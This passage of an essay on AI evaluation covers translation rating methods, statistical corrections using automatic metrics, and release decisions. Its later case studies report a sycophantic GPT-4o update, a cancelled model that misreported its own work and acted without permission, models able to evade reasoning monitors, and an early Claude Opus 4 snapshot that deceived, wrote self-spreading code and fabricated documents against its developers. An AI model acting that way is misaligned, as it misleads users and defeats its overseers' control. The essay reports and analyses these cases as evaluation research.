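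WMT's other major change was to show annotators several translations of the same text together. WMT calls this contrastive ESA, after the error-marking method used the year before. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested it with professional translators, who rated English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and a human. The translators took 53.7 seconds per paragraph with three translations on the screen, 31% less than the 77.8 seconds they took with one, partly because they didn't have to reread the source each time. The average difference between two translators' scores for the same paragraph also fell, from 20 points to 17.

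A translation scored lower when a stronger one was on the same screen, although the effect was very small. Dynamic sampling might increase this effect, since the leading systems would mostly appear beside one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb took the top two places regardless of how many translations were shown together, but Algharb came first when there were two. The gap between them was always less than one point, so the test could not reliably separate them.

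Developers may also need fewer ratings when they compare checkpoints of one model. If two checkpoints give exactly the same answer, its score cancels out of the difference between them, so nobody needs to rate it. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) make identical answers more common by sampling the checkpoints' answers jointly, so that an updated model reuses the base model's answer as often as its own probabilities allow. They already scored each distinct answer only once, and leaving out scores that cancel removed a further 56% and 90% of the remaining scoring for two small language models. The developer must still count each identical pair as a difference of zero, because discarding these pairs would exaggerate the gap between the checkpoints. The experiments used LLM judges, but the same arithmetic applies to human ratings.

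### Correcting a small human sample with automatic scores

Dynamic sampling is a way to choose what people rate, while prediction-powered evaluation uses automatic scores to reduce the noise in ratings a developer already has. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies prediction-powered evaluation to comparisons between two translation systems, but the method would work for any two models with a numerical score for each output.

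Suppose people rate models A and B on the same $L$ texts, drawn at random. Let $d_j$ be A's human score minus B's on text $j$, and let $f_j$ be the same difference on an automatic metric. The metric also scores both models on $U$ further texts that no person has rated. The human-only estimate of A's lead is the average

$$\hat\delta_H = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} d_j, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\delta_H) = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{L}$$

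It is unbiased but noisy, because $L$ is small. The automatic estimate averages the metric over all the texts:

$$\hat\delta_A = \frac{1}{L+U}\sum_{j=1}^{L+U} f_j$$

It has very little noise but is usually biased. The combined estimate starts from the human average and adds a correction:

$$\hat\delta_{PP} = \bar d_L + \lambda\,(\bar f_U - \bar f_L)$$

Here $\bar d_L$ is the human-only estimate, $\bar f_L$ is A's average lead in metric score on the rated texts, and $\bar f_U$ is its average lead on the unrated texts. The difference in brackets estimates how much more or less the rated texts suit A than usual. The weight $\lambda$ converts this difference to the human scale and controls how much it affects the combined estimate. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human ratings.

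If the metric's scores for A are too high by the same average amount on both sets of texts, $\bar f_U$ and $\bar f_L$ rise equally, so the bias cancels and the correction doesn't change. This holds even if the developer trained A on the metric.

For a fixed $\lambda$, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta_{PP}) = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda}{L}\,\text{Cov}(d,f) + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\text{Var}(f)$$

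The middle term is the benefit of the correction, and the last term is the noise that the metric adds. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(d,f)}{(1+L/U)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

Putting this back into the variance gives

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat\delta_{PP})}{\text{Var}(\hat\delta_H)} = 1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and automatic differences. If $\rho = 0.6$ and unrated texts are plentiful, the variance falls by 36%, so 200 rated texts do the work of 200/0.64, or about 312. With only 800 unrated texts, they do the work of about 281.

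In a worked example, translators rate two checkpoints, A and B, on 200 texts, and A leads by 2.0 points out of 100. The differences on single texts have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the standard error of the lead is 1.41. On an automatic metric scaled from 0 to 1, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and correlate at 0.6 with the translators' differences. With 20,000 unrated texts, $\lambda^*$ is about 120 points per unit of the metric. A's average lead on the metric is 0.015 on the rated texts but only 0.005 on the unrated ones, so the rated texts seem to have favored A. The correction is 120 × (0.005 − 0.015) = −1.2 points, which gives a combined estimate of a 0.8-point lead with a standard error of 1.13.

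The developer now has a more precise estimate and a weaker case for A. The metric favours A on both sets of texts, but using it reduces A's estimated lead because the adjustment depends only on the difference between A's metric leads on the two sets.

### Why a metric that disagrees with people can still help

The variance formula contains $\rho^2$, so the sign of the correlation doesn't affect the variance. If a metric's differences were negatively correlated with the human differences, $\lambda^*$ would be negative, and the metric would save as many ratings as one with an equally strong positive correlation. A metric that ranks two models in the wrong order overall can also help, as long as it tracks how the gap between them changes from text to text. A metric is useless here when its differences are uncorrelated with the human differences.

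In practice, metrics that disagree with people tend to be close to useless. On WMT22 English-to-German data, the REUSE metric's average scores for 14 systems correlated at −0.65 with the human averages. But on individual texts, its score differences were almost unrelated to the human ones, and it would have saved less than 1% of the human ratings.

### How much the method saves on translation data

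The paper calculates the saving by averaging $\rho^2$ over all pairs of systems, assuming that unrated texts are plentiful. The table shows the most useful metric for each of five sets of WMT data, and the correlation between that metric's average score for each system and the human average.

| Data | Most useful metric | Correlation across systems | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.94 | 15.5% |
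| English to Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.95 | 13.5% |
| Chinese to English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 0.94 | 9.3% |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.99 | 18.6% |
| Japanese to English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.99 | 10.1% |

These metrics rank whole systems very well, but they save less than a fifth of the ratings. Averaging over hundreds of texts hides a metric's errors on single texts, and those errors limit the saving. The correlation of 0.6 in the example is therefore optimistic. The average correlation over all metrics and pairs of systems was between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the data, and a correlation of 0.2 saves only 4%. BLEU saved between 0.3% and 1.4% on the first four sets in the table.

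The measured savings are also smaller than the 31% reduction in rating time from showing three translations at once. That result comes from one language pair, but it suggests that a developer should improve the rating procedure before looking for a better metric. The two savings can be combined, since one reduces the time per rating and the other reduces the number of ratings. Newer LLM judges may do better than the metrics in the table, although GEMBA-MQM, a GPT-4 judge, saved only 9% on the English-to-Chinese data, about half as much as CometKiwi.

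To test the method, the researchers treated each full set of human ratings as the truth, hid most of the ratings, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times with different samples. The 95% confidence intervals based only on GEMBA were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The combined intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than the human-only ones.

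### Conditions for using the method

The developer has to draw the rated texts at random from the same collection as the unrated ones. If people rate only the hardest texts, $\bar f_L$ and $\bar f_U$ can differ for reasons other than chance, and the metric's bias no longer cancels. A developer who uses the hardest-first order from dynamic sampling therefore can't simply apply this correction afterwards.

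Both models should also translate the same texts. Using separate texts for each model increased the variance of the combined estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the data.

Very small samples need a different significance test. The developer normally estimates $\lambda$ from the same few ratings being adjusted, which can make the result look too certain. In simulations with 20 rated texts and no real difference between the systems, the standard test found a significant difference up to 12.3% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test stayed close to 5%. It repeatedly swaps the two systems' labels at random on each text, recalculates the estimate, and counts how often the new estimate is at least as large as the original.

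Another solution is to fix $\lambda$ in advance using ratings from an earlier project. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so a poor choice makes it less precise but doesn't favour either model.

Every serious candidate needs some human ratings of its own. A metric's bias measured on last month's checkpoints may have changed for the new ones, especially if they have trained on that metric. At WMT25, a correction based on the other systems would probably still have left Shy-hunyuan-MT too high. Comparing ten checkpoints on 200 texts therefore takes 2,000 ratings, however good the metric is.

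### When the judge is no better than the model

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on these savings. If an LLM judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, suppose a model and a judge each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. If they never make the same mistake, their answers differ on 20% of the questions, and the judge is wrong on half of those. The squared correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks is then 0.44, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 44%. If the model shares half of the judge's mistakes, the judge marks those wrong answers correct, and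 the maximum reduction falls to 20%.

This limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge. But it may not apply if the judge has a reference answer or can run the code, because the judge can then be more accurate at grading than at answering.

### When the human ratings leave something out

All these methods treat the human score as the truth, so they reproduce any systematic error in it. The combined estimate approaches the value that an unlimited number of human ratings would give. If raters can't see a fault, or are instructed to ignore it, the combined estimate will be wrong in the same way as human ratings alone, although it requires fewer ratings.

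Combining automatic scores with a small human evaluation can give a worse result than the metric alone if the human ratings are unreliable. In the 2020 WMT data that Freitag and colleagues re-examined, the official human ratings were less reliable than most metrics. Prediction-powered evaluation would have treated the metrics' disagreement with those ratings as bias and removed it, even where the metrics were right.

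More ratings could not have settled how heavily to penalise Serbian written in the wrong alphabet at WMT25. The remedy is to change what people rate. For 2026, WMT planned to attach instructions to each text, such as a required level of formality or a glossary, and to count any failure to follow them as a translation error.

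## Which evaluation should decide a release

Combining automatic scores with human ratings gives a developer a more precise estimate of how good each model is, but the developer must still decide what to do when one evaluation supports a release and another counts against it. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It came to regret its decision and later published an unusually full account of it.

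### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, when preparing updates, the company often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and reviewed the result. One of the April changes was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

The combined model went through four kinds of review:

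- In offline evaluations, OpenAI tested the model on fixed datasets covering maths, coding, chat and personality.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers spent time talking to the model. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
- Safety evaluations mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and a bad result could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but more to track progress than to block launches.
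- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI compared their thumbs ratings, their choices between paired answers, and their usage patterns.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

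The offline evaluations of the update also looked good, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these subjective impressions alone, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

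OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but might have caused the sycophancy together. The changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the thumbs ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

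### How clear the warning was

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, concludes that the company's biggest miss was trusting automatic evaluations and A/B tests over its hands-on "vibe checks". That is a fair reading, but the vibe checks may have given only a very weak warning. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

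Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Their source on the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem informally but never recorded it as an objection to the launch. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and the employees spoke after everyone knew how the launch had gone. The difference matters because launching despite a named fault is much harder to justify than launching despite a vague feeling.

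The A/B tests were also human evidence, so this was a case of ordinary users' quick judgments outweighing specialists' slower ones, rather than a conflict between people and machines. The users' judgments were less independent than they looked, because one of the measures was thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation of a reward. He also reports the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Nearly every user in an A/B test does both.

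Users in the A/B tests favoured HH over the version already in use, while testers who had doubts about launching HH in effect favoured the old version. Neither account covers how the testers would have ranked the other finalists, so both groups might have accepted one of those.

Lambert is more forgiving than Willison. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, almost all of which looked good. Researchers are used to improving measurable scores, so they naturally trust those over gut feeling, and Lambert admits that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. But he quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the data measure the wrong thing.

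### The argument for careful evaluation

One reason to let careful testing by experts decide a release is that it comes closer to measuring what users need. An expert tester uses the model much as a customer would, while OpenAI treats its offline evaluations as a proxy for usefulness. But a few experts can't represent hundreds of millions of users, and they may mistake their own taste for quality. Lambert notes that many people at leading laboratories use special prompts or model versions, which may keep them from seeing what the average user sees. He asks whether the withdrawn GPT-4o might have been a far better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate.

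Testers' personal taste matters less when they have a written standard. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so objecting to a model as sycophantic would not have been just a personal preference. Users can also enjoy something in the moment that is not good for them, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The claim that experts are closer to users' needs is therefore strong when a model breaks a written standard, but weak when the testers only dislike its tone.

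Careful evaluation can also reveal faults that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so its offline scores were unlikely to reveal it. The testers' doubts about the April update are easy to credit in hindsight, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt that way about most updates, their doubts in April were poor evidence of a fault.

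Small samples are less of a problem for finding faults than for ranking models. If a fault appears in 5% of conversations, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it in 60 conversations. If it appears in one conversation in 1,000, they have a 61% chance of missing it even in 500 conversations. Hands-on testing is therefore best for finding common faults that nobody anticipated, and large automatic tests are best for finding rare faults that someone has anticipated.

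Another argument is that a metric loses value as evidence once developers train on it, as OpenAI did with the thumbs ratings. But testers' opinions can influence training too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that internal specialists passed their findings to the fine-tuning team, which then improved later versions. This is sensible, but a model adjusted many times to satisfy the same few testers may come to suit them better than it suits other people. The argument therefore supports using evidence that played no part in training, which could come from new testers or from an automatic test that the training team has never seen.

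Expert time is expensive, so a developer has to choose what experts test. The GPT-4o case suggests they should test the final combined model, because each change had looked beneficial on its own. Inconsistent judgments are a harder problem. Code reviewers were inconsistent in METR's study, and opinions about a chatbot's personality may vary even more. A second group of testers can check whether the first group's concern is real if they don't know what that group thought, and such a check is one sign that a human evaluation can be trusted.

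### The argument for benchmarks

A developer could instead let automatic scores decide and use expert impressions only as ideas for new tests. The main advantage is that the developer can set the rules in advance. A team under pressure to launch can easily find reasons to discount a tester's unease, but it would find it harder to justify ignoring a threshold it set before seeing the results.

However, somebody still has to choose the measures. One measure that favoured HH was how often users came back, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's product team had come to rely on it. Under a fixed rule based on that measure, HH would have launched without discussion.

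Automated tests can also detect differences too small for a panel of experts to see. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tens of thousands of prompts each, all clear violations of its usage policy. Opus 4 gave harmless responses 98.43% of the time, compared with 98.96% for Sonnet 3.7. A developer would need about 3,700 answers from each model for that gap to equal two standard errors.

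A large sample doesn't protect against mistakes in running the test. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, which tests health advice, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. Anthropic also corrected figures for a coding test after it released Claude Opus 4. Supporters of benchmarks can fairly reply that both companies found and fixed their mistakes, and that nobody can rerun a person's impression of a model to check it.

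They can also point out that sycophancy was a known risk. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, so OpenAI failed partly because it lacked a benchmark it could have built years earlier. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. But somebody has to notice a new kind of fault before anyone can write a test for it, and if expert impressions can't delay a release, that person will often be a user.

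### A veto for the experts

Experts and benchmarks tend to miss different faults, so a developer may want to let either one stop a release. Experts could then block a model that has passed every test, but their praise couldn't override a failed test. Their concern counts for more than their praise because an expert who reports a problem has usually seen something wrong, while one who reports none may just not have come across it. If a fault occurs in 2% of conversations, an expert has a 36% chance of not seeing it in 50 conversations.

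The rule is only for determining whether a model is fit for release. If several candidates pass, the developer still has to choose one, and can consider the experts' enthusiasm at that stage because doing so doesn't excuse a fault.

Applied rigidly, the rule would let broken tests block good models, which is a realistic worry given the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. Even well-built tests will sometimes fail a good model by chance. If 20 independent tests each wrongly fail a good model 2% of the time, about a third of good models will fail at least one. A developer who suspects a false result should examine the test, repair it if necessary and rerun it on every candidate, rather than waive it because people like the model.

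The rule also favours the model users already have, which may be no better. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too, but going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If the testers had stopped HH before launch, users would have avoided the worst version but still had GG. A developer who sees a possible fault in a new model should therefore check the current one for it too.

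### When a vague warning is enough

How strong a warning has to be depends on what is at stake. In an illustrative case, a developer gains 2 units from releasing a sound update and loses 40 from releasing a faulty one. Delaying the update to investigate costs 1, and for now assume that the developer also gives up the gain from releasing it. If $p$ is the chance that the update is faulty, releasing it is worth

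$$2(1-p) - 40p = 2 - 42p$$

and delaying it is worth −1. The two are equal when $p = 3/42$, so delay is better once the chance of a fault exceeds about 7%. The developer should hold back an update that is probably fine, because a fault costs 20 times as much as a sound release gains.

The threshold would be even lower if a delay didn't forfeit the gain. If the investigation always gives the right answer and the developer then releases a sound update at full value, delay is worth $2(1-p) - 1$ and is the better choice whenever $p$ exceeds 2.5%. If investigators find only half of the faults and the developer releases every update they clear, the threshold is 5%. Investigators are more likely to miss a fault when the warning is vague, because they don't know what to look for.

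With a gain of $G$, a loss of $L$ and a cost of delay $C$, the threshold in the basic case is

$$p^* = \frac{G + C}{G + L}$$

If the loss were 10 instead of 40, the developer should release unless the chance of a fault exceeded 25%. If the loss were 200, the threshold would be 1.5%. OpenAI could limit its loss because it runs ChatGPT on its own servers and could replace the model within days. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so it should act on weaker warnings.

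### How false alarms change the answer

Suppose that 2% of updates that pass all the automatic tests still have a serious fault. That is below the 7% threshold, so with no other evidence the developer should release them. Now suppose that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 12 of the 20 faulty ones and 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 11% of the updates they feel uneasy about are faulty, but that is above the threshold, so the developer should act on their unease.

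The table covers other false alarm rates. The last column gives the developer's average total gain over 100 updates if it acts on every warning. If it ignores them all, the total is 116.

| Sound updates that draw a warning | Warnings that are right | Gain from acting on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 148 |
| 10% | 11% | 133 |
| 15% | 8% | 119 |
| 20% | 6% | 104 |
| 30% | 4% | 75 |

Acting on the testers' warnings is worthwhile only if they object to no more than about 16% of sound updates. That limit rises to about 48% if an investigation can perfectly identify the sound updates and the developer can release them later with no loss of value. Both limits depend on how common faults are. If only 1% of updates were faulty, the 16% limit would fall to about 8%.

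A rule that lets any single tester stop a release can easily exceed these limits. Suppose ten testers judge independently, and each objects to 20% of faulty updates and 3% of sound ones. At least one will object to 89% of the faulty updates but also to 26% of the sound ones, so a warning is right only 6.5% of the time. This is just below the threshold, so the developer would do slightly better to ignore the warning. Requiring two objections would stop 62% of faulty updates and only 3.5% of sound ones, and a warning would be right 27% of the time. This works only if the testers write down their views before talking to each other.

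These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A developer can record every warning and see how the released updates turned out, but it may never learn whether an update it stopped would have caused harm. Giving the doubtful update to a small group of volunteers would provide some evidence with much less risk than a full release. Managers also affect the rates. Testers will object too often if managers blame them for missed faults but never for needless delays, and they will stop objecting if managers override every objection.

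### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025, OpenAI listed hallucination, deception, reliability and personality among the behaviour problems that could now block a launch. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users could opt in to give feedback before launch. Since failed safety tests could already block a launch, the new policy is close to the asymmetric rule. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object, or who could overrule them.

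The commercial pressure to please users continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed is its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before a planned October launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to the article, it was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had and hadn't done and at asking the user's permission before going ahead with tasks, and it sometimes used outside tools when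 that might be unsafe.

Which model ranked higher therefore depended on the evaluation, and OpenAI based its decision on the worse results. In April 2025, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so the cancellation suggests that the new policy has had an effect. The cancellation is weaker evidence about vague warnings, because the reported reasons were poor results on specific tests.

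OpenAI does not let every bad result block a release, however. It released GPT-6 Astra even though its tests indicated that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their written reasoning. OpenAI noted that this finding came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

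Outsiders can't easily check where OpenAI sets its threshold for releasing a model. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, welcomed the cancellation but called for independent oversight of these decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. If Barez is right, OpenAI should judge the next model on new tests as well as those on which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly.

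### Anthropic and the early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was also cautious, but in a different way, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It tested several snapshots (checkpoints) of the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Different snapshots did best in different fields, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers a report with the scores of all of them. Relying on the highest scores tends to overestimate what the released model can do, because the highest of several scores is often high partly by chance (the winner's curse), but overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it.

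One team wrote the report, another reviewed it critically, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The evidence neither established nor ruled out that Opus 4 had reached the level of risk that requires a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, so Anthropic released the model with those safeguards as a precaution. A developer with doubts about a model may therefore be able to release it with stronger safeguards instead of launching it as planned or holding it back.

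Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an outside group, to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. In most of the tests, Apollo instructed the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Apollo found more strategic deception than in any leading model it had studied before. The snapshot sometimes tried to write self-spreading programs or fabricated legal documents to undermine its developers' intentions, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed. It advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even inside the company.

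Anthropic had already noticed similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which it had not yet fixed. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes to the training. Anthropic also argued that the artificial scenarios made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it called the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

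There is no good evidence that a benchmark favoured this snapshot, so the case is not a known rank reversal. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's new models outperformed OpenAI's latest ones on a software engineering benchmark, but those were the released versions. The results in Anthropic's system card are also for the final model unless otherwise noted.

The weakest part of the process was how Anthropic decided that the problem was solved. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and concluded from similar scenarios, including some in its own automatic audit, that the model would behave roughly like other deployed models. This may well be correct, because Anthropic had identified the main cause and found that the final model very rarely followed such harmful instructions. But the evidence would have been stronger if Apollo had also tested the final model, on both the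 original scenarios and some new ones.
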